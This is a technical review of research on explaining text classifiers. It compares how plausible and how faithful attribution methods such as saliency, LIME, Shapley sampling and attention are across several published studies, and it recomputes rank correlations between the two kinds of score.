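Both versions of saliency, and the L2-norm versions of input×gradient and guided backpropagation, are gradient variants in which positive and negative entries cannot cancel. These four rank highest for faithfulness in all nine combinations of dataset and architecture, including the three with the LSTM, and they usually lead on plausibility too. Atanasova and colleagues therefore recommend gradient methods, which also take far less computation.

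### A conclusion about models, not methods

Atanasova and colleagues conclude that plausibility and faithfulness are separate properties because a model with high faithfulness scores doesn't necessarily have high plausibility scores. On e-SNLI, for example, saliency with the L2 norm is more plausible on BERT than on the CNN (0.615 against 0.600) but less faithful (38.01 against 34.16, where lower is more faithful). This compares models, so it doesn't show whether the two scores rank attribution methods the same way.

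The masking curve is also a poor tool for comparing models. It tracks the classifier's performance as more words are masked, so a weaker classifier starts lower and tends to have a smaller area under its curve, whatever the explanation. On film reviews, all nine variants beat the random baseline with the LSTM, scoring between 35.87 and 46.00, whereas only one does with BERT, by 0.21. The LSTM is the only classifier that barely learned the task, so its better scores are unlikely to mean that its explanations are more faithful. The paper gives a single random baseline per dataset, shared by all three architectures, so readers can't correct for differences in classifier performance.

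On tweets, the CNN's plausibility score is higher than BERT's with six of the nine variants, equal with one and lower with two. Its best score is 0.816 against BERT's 0.774, even though BERT is the better classifier. This contradicts another of their remarks about models, that the CNN and LSTM always have lower plausibility scores than BERT, which they take as a sign that better models agree more with people. The remark may concern only e-SNLI, but it has exceptions there too, the clearest being input×gradient with the mean (0.435 for the CNN and 0.356 for BERT). Atanasova's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text*, includes the study as a chapter and keeps the remark unchanged.

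### Do the two scores rank the methods alike?

With the published scores, we can compare methods on one model at a time. We calculated the Spearman correlations below ourselves. We reversed the sign of the masking score, so a positive correlation means that more plausible methods also tend to be more faithful.

| Classifier and dataset | All nine variants | Near-duplicates merged (seven) | Without the four leading gradient variants (five) |
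|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, e-SNLI | 0.76 | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| BERT, reviews | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| BERT, tweets | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| CNN, e-SNLI | 0.61 | 0.39 | −0.60 |
| CNN, reviews | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| CNN, tweets | 0.63 | 0.32 | −0.50 |
| LSTM, reviews | 0.74 | 0.58 | −0.21 |

With all nine variants included, all seven correlations are positive, and four exceed the 0.70 needed for significance. For the LSTM, leaving one version of guided backpropagation out of each calculation gives correlations of 0.88 on e-SNLI and 0.59 on tweets. Taken at face value, this is fairly good agreement, and better than the paper's conclusion suggests.

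Three of the nine methods score almost the same. Saliency with the mean, saliency with the L2 norm and guided backpropagation with the L2 norm never differ by more than 0.002 in plausibility or 0.8 in faithfulness on the same classifier. Guided backpropagation matches saliency on BERT because it changes the gradient only at ReLUs, units that set negative values to zero, and BERT uses a different unit. Counting these three as separate methods inflates the agreement between plausibility and faithfulness when they do well on both. If saliency with the L2 norm represents all three, the correlations stay positive, but only two exceed 0.79, the threshold for seven methods.

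The last column excludes the four leading gradient variants, leaving the three perturbation methods and the two gradient variants whose entries cancel. Among these five methods, the correlation is positive on three classifiers and negative on four, and none of the values is significant. The two scores therefore agree mainly in ranking gradient variants higher when their entries don't cancel. This is a much narrower finding than that plausible methods are faithful.

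The faithfulness score for Shapley sampling with BERT on e-SNLI, 56.05 with a standard deviation of 0.71, is identical to the random baseline in both numbers, which looks like a copying error. Excluding Shapley sampling raises the correlation from 0.76 to 0.81 over the remaining eight variants. The low correlation for the CNN on film reviews mostly reflects noise in the plausibility scores, since seven of the nine lie between 0.113 and 0.125, with standard deviations of up to 0.005 across the five training runs.

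### Opposite results for two methods on tweets

The correlations are averages over methods, and they hide some large disagreements. The clearest is between two methods on the CNN for tweets:

| | Plausibility (higher is better) | Masking curve (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 0.789 | 64.72 |
| Random baseline | 0.573 | 56.45 |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | 0.501 | 44.93 |

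Shapley sampling matches people's markings far better than chance, but masking the words it ranks highest lowers the classifier's performance less than masking random words does. Guided backpropagation with the mean agrees with people less than a random ranking does, but masking its top-ranked words lowers performance more than masking random words. Each method therefore beats the other on one score. This result doesn't depend on the shared random baseline, since the two methods differ from each other by 0.288 in plausibility and almost 20 points in faithfulness, with standard deviations of at most 0.006 and 1.75.

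Like Shapley sampling, LIME, occlusion and input×gradient with the mean score above chance on plausibility and worse than chance on faithfulness for this classifier. Even so, a developer who chose the most plausible variant would have picked saliency with the mean, which is within 0.1 points of the most faithful variant.

Atanasova and colleagues also scored explanations of *untrained* networks, which have random weights and have learned nothing about the task. For BERT on e-SNLI, the plausibility of saliency with the L2 norm falls from 0.615 in the trained network to 0.255 in the untrained one, below the random baseline. For the LSTM on e-SNLI, it falls only from 0.502 to 0.410, still well above the baseline of 0.297 and higher than occlusion gets on the *trained* LSTM (0.358). On film reviews, training the LSTM raises the plausibility of saliency only from 0.106 to 0.108. A plausibility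 score above chance can evidently come from the architecture or the word vectors, without any training on the task.

### Shapley values and LIME first on both scores

Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, reached a more optimistic conclusion and found that different methods performed best. They trained BERT and its successor RoBERTa to classify the sentiment of film review sentences (SST-2), the intent of voice assistant commands (SNIPS) and the topic of newsgroup posts (20Newsgroups). They compared Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients, input×gradient and two attention methods. Shapley values and LIME came out best on both faithfulness and plausibility, and Lu and Ma suggest that developers could optimise explanations for both at once.

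The table shows faithfulness results for 20Newsgroups. Log-odds is the average logarithm of the ratio between the predicted class's probability after the top words are replaced and its probability before, so lower is better. The GPT-4 row shows the scores for words that GPT-4 picked as evidence for the topic without access to the classifier.

| Method | Compr. ↑ (BERT) | Suff. ↓ (BERT) | Log-odds ↓ (BERT) | Compr. ↑ (RoBERTa) | Suff. ↓ (RoBERTa) | Log-odds ↓ (RoBERTa) |
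|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.89 | −0.06 | −5.97 | 0.84 | −0.09 | −5.47 |
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.14 | −3.51 | 0.57 | 0.25 | −3.13 |
| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.31 | −3.27 | 0.57 | 0.34 | −3.43 |
| Raw attention | 0.44 | 0.42 | −2.23 | 0.20 | 0.63 | −0.95 |
| Input×gradient | 0.27 | 0.56 | −1.17 | 0.23 | 0.52 | −1.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.96 | 0.22 | 0.52 | −1.25 |
| Attention rollout | 0.13 | 0.68 | −0.63 | 0.12 | 0.65 | −0.58 |

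Replacing the words that Shapley values ranked highest typically cut BERT's probability by a factor of about 400, compared with 2.6 for integrated gradients. Shapley values also led on SST-2 and did about as well as LIME on SNIPS.

The plausibility half of the result is much weaker. Lu and Ma had no human rationales for these datasets, so they asked GPT-4 to rank the words of each text by their contribution to the label. The plausibility score therefore measures agreement with GPT-4, as a proxy for agreement with people. To check the proxy, they compared GPT-4's rankings with those of one NLP researcher on 74 to 86 texts per combination of dataset and model. The rank correlations were 0.71 and 0.77 on SST-2, and 0.86 and 0.83 on SNIPS. That's decent agreement, but with only one person, who works in the field, and the check didn't include 20Newsgroups.

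Even agreement with GPT-4 was modest. The correlation over complete rankings was weak for all methods. Lu and Ma did find that Shapley values and LIME shared more than 60 per cent of their top four words with GPT-4's on SST-2 and SNIPS. But the texts there average only 7.4 to 8.9 words, and two random choices of four words would share 54 per cent on average at the shorter length and 45 per cent at the longer. The overlap is therefore above chance, but by less than 60 per cent suggests.

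GPT-4 had no information about the inside of either classifier, yet the words it chose were more faithful than those of both gradient methods, and on RoBERTa about as faithful as LIME's. This makes sense if the classifiers used much the same evidence as a reader would. A post asking where to buy voice synthesis chips belongs under electronics because of words like "chips", and a text of 24 to 29 words has few other cues. When a model relies on the obvious words, any method that finds them does well on both scores. Lu and Ma's result may therefore be more informative about the tasks than about the methods.

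Lu and Ma don't specify how they aggregated input×gradient to one number per word, and their choice may also have put the gradient methods at a disadvantage. In Atanasova and colleagues' results for BERT on e-SNLI, the choice of aggregation alone moved the method from first place to last on faithfulness.

### Perturbation methods and erasure tests

Perturbation methods remove words, as comprehensiveness and sufficiency do, so they have an advantage on these scores. The example of "a dull film, Friday" showed this for occlusion with one highlighted word.

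In a simple case, the advantage extends to Shapley values and to any number of highlighted words. Suppose each word $i$ contributes a fixed amount $a_i$ to the probability, so that removing a set of words $S$ gives

$$m(x \setminus S) = m(x) - \sum_{i \in S} a_i .$$

When each word $i$ adds a fixed amount $a_i$ to the classifier's score, regardless of which other words are present, occlusion and Shapley values both assign it exactly $a_i$. Comprehensiveness for the top $k$ words is the sum of their $a_i$, and sufficiency is the sum over all the other words. Ranking words by $a_i$ therefore gives the highest possible comprehensiveness and the lowest possible sufficiency at every $k$, so no other method can do better on either score, whatever the model does internally.

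In real models, a word's effect can depend on the other words, so the guarantee doesn't hold. Occlusion then gives no information about the effect of removing ten words at once. Shapley sampling gives more, because it measures each word's effect in texts that range from nearly empty to nearly complete. The erasure scores use the same kinds of text.

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, found this pattern on film reviews. They trained one BERT classifier to 96.5 per cent accuracy and compared ten variants on it. For plausibility they used a more complete set of human rationales, which covers 31 per cent of the words, so a random ranking would get a mean average precision of roughly 0.31. They averaged sufficiency and comprehensiveness over 19 cut-offs, from 5 to 95 per cent of the words.

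| Method | Mean average precision ↑ | Token F1 ↑ | Sufficiency ↓ | Comprehensiveness ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC (mask optimisation) | 0.469 | 0.473 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Occlusion | 0.448 | 0.432 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.439 | 0.428 | below 0.02 | 0.728 |
| Input×gradient, norm | 0.396 | 0.436 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| Saliency, norm | 0.392 | 0.435 | 0.132 | 0.287 |
| Integrated gradients, sum | 0.381 | 0.431 | 0.048 | 0.528 |
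| LIME | 0.380 | 0.436 | 0.047 | 0.496 |
| Integrated gradients, norm | 0.369 | 0.428 | 0.122 | 0.274 |
| Input×gradient, sum | 0.340 | 0.425 | 0.239 | 0.248 |
| Saliency, sum | 0.340 | 0.425 | 0.260 | 0.246 |

Shapley sampling scores far higher than the other methods on comprehensiveness. Brinner and Zarrieß call this unsurprising because the method is closely connected to how the scores are calculated.

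Atanasova and colleagues had obtained the opposite order with the same architecture on the same collection of reviews. In their tests, saliency was the most faithful variant on BERT, and Shapley sampling and occlusion were among the worst. A likely reason is the choice of replacement for removed words. Brinner and Zarrieß used padding tokens both in their perturbation methods and in the test. Atanasova and colleagues used a value of zero for occlusion but a mask token in the test, so their occlusion scores measured the effect of a different replacement from the one tested. This explanation is untested, and the studies differ in other ways. For example, Brinner and Zarrieß occluded five tokens at a time instead of one, and measured the drop in probability, not in the classifier's overall performance. Whatever the cause, the reversal means that neither group of methods is consistently more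 faithful for BERT on film reviews.

Whether the advantage is unfair depends on what a faithful explanation is for. If the aim is to predict what the model would do without certain words, a method that tests this directly is better. If the aim is to find what the model relied on when it processed the complete text, the method and the test both assume that the model's behaviour on texts full of padding reveals how it handles normal ones. If that assumption is wrong, both will be wrong and the score won't show it. Lu and Ma's results give some reason for concern because Shapley values had negative sufficiency, meaning that the classifiers were more confident when given only the selected words than when given the whole post.

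*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful with respect to a family of interventions if it predicts their effects within some tolerance (agreement) and the model's training covered the altered inputs (validity). By this definition, gradient methods fail on agreement because sensitivity to tiny changes doesn't match the effect of removing words, while perturbation methods fail on validity because their baselines are unlike the training data. For masking, training the model on masked texts would fix the validity problem.

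### Optimising an explanation for both scores

Brinner and Zarrieß's MaRC goes further than Shapley sampling by building the erasure scores into its objective. It gives each word a mask value between 0 and 1 and blends the word's embedding with that of a padding token accordingly. It then adjusts the mask by gradient descent until a small visible part of the text yields the label and the hidden part doesn't. Another term in the objective rewards masks that change smoothly from word to word, so MaRC highlights phrases instead of scattered words. This should raise plausibility, because people mark phrases too.

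The smoothness term makes MaRC's highlights more plausible. Without it, mean average precision falls from 0.469 to 0.425, and a score that counts matching phrases falls from 0.163 to 0.091. Comprehensiveness, a faithfulness score, rises slightly from 0.518 to 0.535. Since the classifier is the same in both cases, the extra plausibility comes from the shape of the highlights rather than a better account of the model. The smooth masks are hardly deceptive, since they remain nearly as faithful as the others, but they show that a method can gain plausibility without gaining faithfulness. MaRC is also slow, taking two to three minutes per review.

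Across the ten variants, we calculate that mean average precision has a rank correlation of 0.69 with comprehensiveness and 0.74 with sufficiency. Both exceed the 0.65 needed for statistical significance with ten methods, although several variants are again closely related. With token F1 as the plausibility score, the correlation with comprehensiveness drops to 0.47. Shapley sampling ranks third of ten on mean average precision but ties for seventh on token F1, where all methods except MaRC score within 0.011 of each other.

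### Other comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The choice of faithfulness score can matter even more. Dhaini and colleagues tested eight methods on film reviews with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. SHAP, a widely used implementation of Shapley values, was the best on all three plausibility scores and the worst on the masking curve. DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a baseline input, has a soft comprehensiveness of 0.095, the second lowest of the eight. Saliency has 0.251 and also leads on soft sufficiency. These results don't support the paper's claim that DeepLIFT is the most faithful method, particularly on the soft scores. DeepLIFT is ahead only on a fourth score, which measures how steeply the model's performance falls as the top words are dropped.

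We correlated one of the plausibility scores, the area under the precision-recall curve, with each of the four faithfulness scores across the eight methods. We set all signs so that a positive correlation means agreement.

| Faithfulness score | Correlation with plausibility |
|---|---|
| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.43 |
| Soft sufficiency | 0.05 |
| Area under the masking curve | −0.07 |
| Steepness of the drop in performance | −0.86 |

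For the same explanations of the same classifier, the plausibility and faithfulness rankings range from moderate agreement to an almost complete reversal. The correlation of −0.86 exceeds the usual significance threshold for eight methods (0.74 in absolute value), but it should be read with caution because it is the most extreme of four results. Seven of the eight plausibility scores also lie between 0.245 and 0.256, so small errors could reorder them.

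*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (Qureshi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares LIME, integrated gradients, input×gradient and attention on abusive posts in English and in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Leaving attention aside, the methods ranked in the same order for plausibility and faithfulness on English posts. With a fixed number of top words highlighted, integrated gradients had a token F1 of 0.39, and removing those words lowered the model's confidence by 0.72. The corresponding figures were 0.38 and 0.63 for input×gradient, and 0.19 and 0.25 for LIME. On Hinglish posts, LIME was the most plausible, with an F1 of 0.45, but removing its top words lowered confidence by only 0.41. Input×gradient was the least plausible, with an F1 of 0.16, but removing its top words lowered confidence by 0.68.

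However, Qureshi and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each method, with a penalty whenever that method's explanations departed from the human rationales. A difference between LIME and input×gradient may therefore be a difference between two classifiers. The cut-off also affects the results. For integrated gradients on Hinglish, highlighting all words above a threshold instead of a fixed number doubles the drop in confidence from 0.41 to 0.82 but hardly changes token F1.

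All these comparisons use fairly small classifiers. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested gradient and attention attributions on seven language models, most with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. For each text they kept the top 20 per cent of tokens and checked how often these preserved the model's prediction better than 50 random selections of the same size. Chance performance is 50 per cent. With the other tokens deleted, gradients beat random selection less than half the time for five of the seven models on film review sentences. They also often ranked function words at the start of a sentence highest, placing "a" above "gorgeous", so they were implausible as well as unfaithful. On e-SNLI, by contrast, gradients beat random selection 97 per cent of the time for one version of Llama 3.1.

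Basu and Chakraborty also asked whether more plausible explanations of individual texts are more likely to be faithful. For three of the models on e-SNLI, they measured the correlation between each explanation's win rate and its overlap with the human rationale, using about 400 texts per model. All correlations were between -0.04 and 0.04. With that many texts they would probably have detected a correlation of 0.14 or more, so any relationship on these models is weak at best. The positive correlations that Atanasova and colleagues found on e-SNLI compare methods instead of texts, so the two results don't conflict.

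## Attention weights compared with gradients and LIME

Atanasova and colleagues left attention weights out of their comparison, although the weights require no computation beyond the model's own prediction. The year before, DeYoung and colleagues had tested attention weights, plain gradients and LIME on all seven ERASER datasets.

Besides film reviews, e-SNLI and the commonsense questions (CoS-E), ERASER contains four reading tasks. In Evidence Inference, the model reads a clinical trial report, averaging 4,761 tokens, and decides whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome. In BoolQ, it answers yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. In FEVER, it decides whether a source text supports a claim, and in MultiRC, it answers questions that require information from several sentences.

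The classifier runs each text through BERT and then an LSTM. A single attention layer at the end combines the LSTM's outputs into one vector by taking a weighted average, and a word's attention score is its weight in that average. The texts in Evidence Inference and BoolQ were too long for BERT, so DeYoung and colleagues used simpler word vectors for those two datasets.

Each cell below gives the area under the precision-recall curve (plausibility, higher is better), then comprehensiveness (higher is better), then sufficiency (lower is better).

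| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 / −0.002 / −0.023 | 0.016 / 0.046 / −0.138 | 0.014 / 0.006 / −0.128 | 0.014 / −0.001 / −0.026 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 / 0.010 / 0.022 | 0.072 / 0.024 / 0.031 | 0.073 / 0.028 / −0.154 | 0.074 / 0.000 / 0.005 |
| Film reviews | 0.417 / 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.385 / 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.280 / 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.259 / 0.058 / 0.330 |
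| FEVER | 0.235 / 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.232 / 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.291 / 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.244 / 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 / 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.224 / 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.208 / 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.186 / 0.029 / 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 / 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.585 / 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.544 / 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.594 / 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 / 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.416 / 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.513 / 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.357 / 0.081 / 0.487 |

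Attention is the most plausible method on five datasets (Evidence Inference, BoolQ, film reviews, MultiRC and CoS-E), but it is not the most faithful on any dataset. LIME ranks first on both faithfulness scores on every dataset except Evidence Inference, where the gradient ranks first. The most plausible method is therefore also the most faithful only on FEVER and e-SNLI, where LIME ranks first on all three scores.

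Two of those five dissociations look like artefacts. On Evidence Inference and BoolQ, attention scores above 0.5 for plausibility while gradients and LIME are at chance. But the classifiers barely learned these tasks (F1 scores of 0.43 and 0.47), and removing the words with the most attention barely changes their output. A method that gave every word the same weight could get about the same plausibility score. By convention, the precision-recall curve starts at a precision of 1 and a recall of 0. If all words tie, its only other point has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of marked words, roughly 0.014 in Evidence Inference. If the software joins the two points with a straight line, the area is (1 + 0.014) / 2 = 0.507, against a published 0.506. The same calculation for BoolQ gives 0.537, close to the published 0.525. We suspect that most words had tied attention scores on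 these long texts, but we have not checked this against the raw outputs.

On the other three datasets, film reviews, MultiRC and CoS-E, the three methods rank in exactly opposite orders on plausibility and comprehensiveness. Attention's lead in plausibility on CoS-E means little, because its score is only 0.012 above the random baseline. LIME matches people's markings on CoS-E less well than a random ranking does, but removing its top words lowers the model's confidence about three times as much as removing random words.

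LIME also has a built-in advantage on the erasure scores because it is a perturbation method. Comparing attention with gradients avoids that problem, and the results are more mixed than DeYoung and colleagues' conclusion that attention may be plausible but not faithful suggests. Attention is more plausible than the gradient on six datasets and scores lower on comprehensiveness on all seven, but it does slightly better on sufficiency on five of the seven, by 0.009 to 0.015.

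### Hate speech

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. If most of the three considered a post hateful or offensive, annotators also highlighted the words that justified the label, about 5.5 in an average post of 23 tokens. Mathew and colleagues explained several classifiers with LIME, and also used attention to explain those that had an attention layer. They computed comprehensiveness and sufficiency on the top five words.

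In the table, BiRNN is a recurrent network that reads the post in both directions, and CNN-GRU combines a convolutional and a recurrent network. "Supervised" marks models whose attention Mathew and colleagues trained to match the annotators' highlights.

| Model and method | Token F1 ↑ | Area under precision-recall curve ↑ | Comprehensiveness ↑ | Sufficiency ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-GRU, LIME | 0.385 | 0.648 | 0.316 | −0.082 |
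| BiRNN without attention, LIME | 0.361 | 0.605 | 0.421 | −0.051 |
| BiRNN with attention, attention | 0.369 | 0.643 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| BiRNN with attention, LIME | 0.386 | 0.650 | 0.308 | −0.075 |
| Supervised BiRNN, attention | 0.506 | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| Supervised BiRNN, LIME | 0.407 | 0.685 | 0.343 | −0.075 |
| BERT, attention | 0.497 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.468 | 0.747 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
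| Supervised BERT, attention | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| Supervised BERT, LIME | 0.452 | 0.722 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

The supervised BiRNN's attention overlaps most with human rationales, but it ranks ninth of ten on comprehensiveness and eighth on sufficiency. LIME on the supervised BERT has the best comprehensiveness (0.500), and LIME on the CNN-GRU has the best sufficiency (−0.082). So no combination of model and attribution method scores best on both plausibility and faithfulness, or even on both faithfulness measures.

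These are comparisons between different models, though, and a model's confidence affects how far its probabilities can fall. Four of the models have both a LIME and an attention explanation, which allows a fairer test. On the BiRNN with ordinary attention and on the supervised BERT, LIME does better than attention on all four scores in the table. On the supervised BiRNN, attention is clearly more plausible, but LIME is better on both faithfulness scores. On plain BERT, attention is more plausible and has marginally higher comprehensiveness, but LIME has better sufficiency. The plausibility and faithfulness scores therefore completely favour different methods only on the supervised BiRNN, whose attention had been trained on the human highlights.

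HateXplain is still in use, for instance in *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026), but some of its labels are doubtful. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports a model that disagreed with the dataset on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed these posts and found problems in 335 of them. A highlight that justifies a questionable label is a poor standard for plausibility. Because attention and LIME are scored on the same posts, the problem may affect their absolute scores more than the comparison between the two methods.

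### Clinical coding

Hospitals assign standard codes to the diagnoses and procedures in a patient's record, mainly for billing and statistics. When software suggests a code, a human coder still has to find the evidence for it among thousands of words, so highlights are useful.

In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) tested attention and gradient methods on this task. They used 61 hospital discharge summaries, each with about 14 codes, on which professional coders had marked evidence. Their model's final attention layer has separate weights for each code, so its attention explanations depend on the label, unlike those from the attention inside BERT. They trained the model ten times and averaged the results.

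The table gives scores for the normally trained model. AttInGrad is Edin and colleagues' own method, which multiplies a token's attention weight by its input×gradient score. Attention×gradient multiplies the weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight.

| Method | Token F1, per cent ↑ | Comprehensiveness ↑ | Sufficiency ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttInGrad | 41.5 ± 3.2 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
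| Attention | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Attention×gradient | 34.8 ± 5.0 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 ± 3.2 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Input×gradient, L2 | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT | 31.2 ± 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Attention rollout | 3.1 ± 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Random baseline | 0.4 ± 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

Attention beats the three pure gradient methods on plausibility, as in most of ERASER. Here it also beats them on comprehensiveness but loses to them on sufficiency, the opposite of the usual pattern in ERASER. We calculate rank correlations across six methods, leaving out rollout, which does badly on everything. Token F1 has a correlation of 0.77 with comprehensiveness and −0.77 with sufficiency, where positive values mean agreement. Neither reaches the 0.89 needed for significance. Still, a researcher who reported only one faithfulness score could have concluded either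 that plausibility and faithfulness agree or that they disagree, depending on the score.

Attention's F1 also varies much more between training runs than that of the gradient methods, so much that a run one standard deviation below average does no better than input×gradient. Edin and colleagues found that attention often falls on punctuation and other tokens without letters or digits. They suspect that the model stores information about nearby words at these positions, and that the positions differ from run to run. In runs where more of the top five tokens were of this kind, attention and AttInGrad had both lower F1 and lower comprehensiveness (correlations between −0.71 and −0.89). Plausibility and comprehensiveness therefore rise and fall together across training runs for these two methods.

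When Edin and colleagues set the scores of such tokens to zero, attention's F1 rose from 36.5 to 40.2 per cent, although the model hadn't changed. If the model does use information stored at the punctuation marks, the edited explanation omits part of what it used. They report only plausibility for this test, so the effect on faithfulness is unknown.

The advantage of attention also depends on whether the model predicted the code correctly. For codes the model predicted correctly, attention has an F1 of 39.6 per cent and input×gradient has 33.4 per cent. For codes that the coders assigned but the model missed, the scores are 27.7 and 27.2 per cent.

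Edin and colleagues could not include perturbation methods in the full comparison because LIME and KernelSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values, took about 45 minutes per record. They tested LIME on one trained model, where its F1 was 36.1 per cent, slightly below attention's 38.3, but they did not measure its faithfulness. It is therefore untested whether LIME beats attention on erasure scores in this domain, as it does in ERASER and HateXplain.

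The human markings are incomplete here too. If a record mentions hypertension several times, the coders may have marked only the first mention. Partly for this reason, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) built a new dataset in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*. It averages 36 marked passages for 15 codes per document, compared with 14 passages for 12 codes in the dataset that Edin and colleagues used. Li and colleagues examined faithfulness only for attention, on three coding models, so they don't rank attention against gradients.

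Other recent work on clinical coding concentrates on plausibility. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) follows up Edin and colleagues' study by examining the data and the measures of overlap more closely. In *From Documents to Spans* (2026), people judged 4,497 of 4,645 extracted passages (97 per cent) to be plausible evidence for their codes. A language model had already screened all the passages for plausibility, and the figure doesn't measure whether a coding model relied on them.

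### Misogyny detection

In *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) trained BERT classifiers on English and Italian tweets. They then more informally examined individual explanations from plain gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and an occlusion method called SOC. They judged plausibility by comparing the explanations with their own expectations, and faithfulness by erasing one token at a time.

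One classifier labelled the sentence "You are a smart woman" as misogynous. Erasing "woman" lowered the probability of that label by 0.48. SHAP and SOC gave the word by far the highest score (0.78 and 0.52). The plain gradient gave "woman" and "smart" nearly equal scores (0.27 and 0.25), and integrated gradients gave "woman" a negative score, which would make it evidence against misogyny. Attanasio and colleagues count the explanations that highlight "woman" as plausible, because researchers already knew that such classifiers overreact to words for women.

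This idea of plausibility differs from the one in ERASER. Nobody would mark "woman" as a reason to call the sentence misogynous. The explanation is plausible only to someone who has a good theory of how the model fails. Judged that way, plausibility is closer to faithfulness, which explains how Attanasio and colleagues could recommend SHAP and SOC on both criteria from the same examples.

Some of their results are less favourable to SHAP and SOC. In a tweet that the model correctly classified as misogynous, both methods gave high scores to several offensive words, as people would expect. Erasing one of those words lowered the probability by 0.13, but erasing either of two others changed it by less than 0.01. The high scores for those two words were plausible but failed the faithfulness test. However, erasing the words one at a time could have missed their joint effect, as with "dull" and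 "boring" earlier.

Attanasio and colleagues rejected attention as neither plausible nor faithful after inspecting attention maps, which varied across layers and heads. Their verdict is much harsher than the other studies support, and the type of attention probably explains much of the difference. In ERASER, the BiRNNs and clinical coding, a single layer just before the output produces one set of weights. The basic BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and large language models have many more, so researchers must choose how to combine the weights into one explanation. Rollout, one way of combining them, had an F1 of only 3.1 per cent in clinical coding.

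*User‐Based Evaluation of Explainability Techniques for Misogyny Detection in Code‐Mixed Hindi–English* (Yadav, Kaushik and McDaid, 2026) tests three explanation techniques with users. One of its measures is simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's output, so users have to judge the model as well as the highlights.

### The dispute over attention, and the appeal to intuition

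Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace started the dispute with "Attention is not Explanation". They compared attention in LSTM classifiers with input×gradient and with the effect of leaving out one word, found that the rankings correlated only weakly, and concluded that attention does not give faithful explanations. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied with "Attention is not not Explanation". According to *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021), their position is that attention explanations are often plausible even if they are not always faithful. If so, both sides could be right, because one side's claim is about faithfulness and the other's is about plausibility. The scores above only partly fit this reading, since attention scored better on comprehensiveness than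 the pure gradient methods in clinical coding.

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) questioned Jain and Wallace's test, arguing that if attention should agree with established methods, those methods should also agree with each other. They compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP on five datasets of film reviews and sentence pairs. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which has the same scale as Spearman's.

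On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, attention rollout correlated with the other methods at only 0.05 to 0.27. But the other methods' correlations with one another were hardly higher. The two versions of SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, correlated at 0.04 to 0.18. The only moderate correlations were between each version of SHAP and the method it builds on.

Low correlations can exaggerate the disagreement, because correlation also depends on how the methods rank unimportant words. Neely and colleagues show a review sentence where the methods highlight roughly the same words but their average correlation is 0.01.

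Their LSTM results fit Jain and Wallace's argument better. On film reviews, the five other methods correlated with one another at 0.44 to 0.97, while attention correlated with them at only 0.11 to 0.25. Several of the five methods share the same gradients, which inflates their agreement, but LIME does not use gradients and still correlated with integrated gradients at 0.50 and 0.65. The claim that all methods disagree anyway is therefore not a good defence of attention on LSTMs, though these results don't prove that attention was wrong.

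Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using agreement between methods as a test. They recommend trying several methods and having people check which explanations match human intuition for the task. They add that researchers can combine this approach with diagnostic scores such as those of Atanasova and colleagues.

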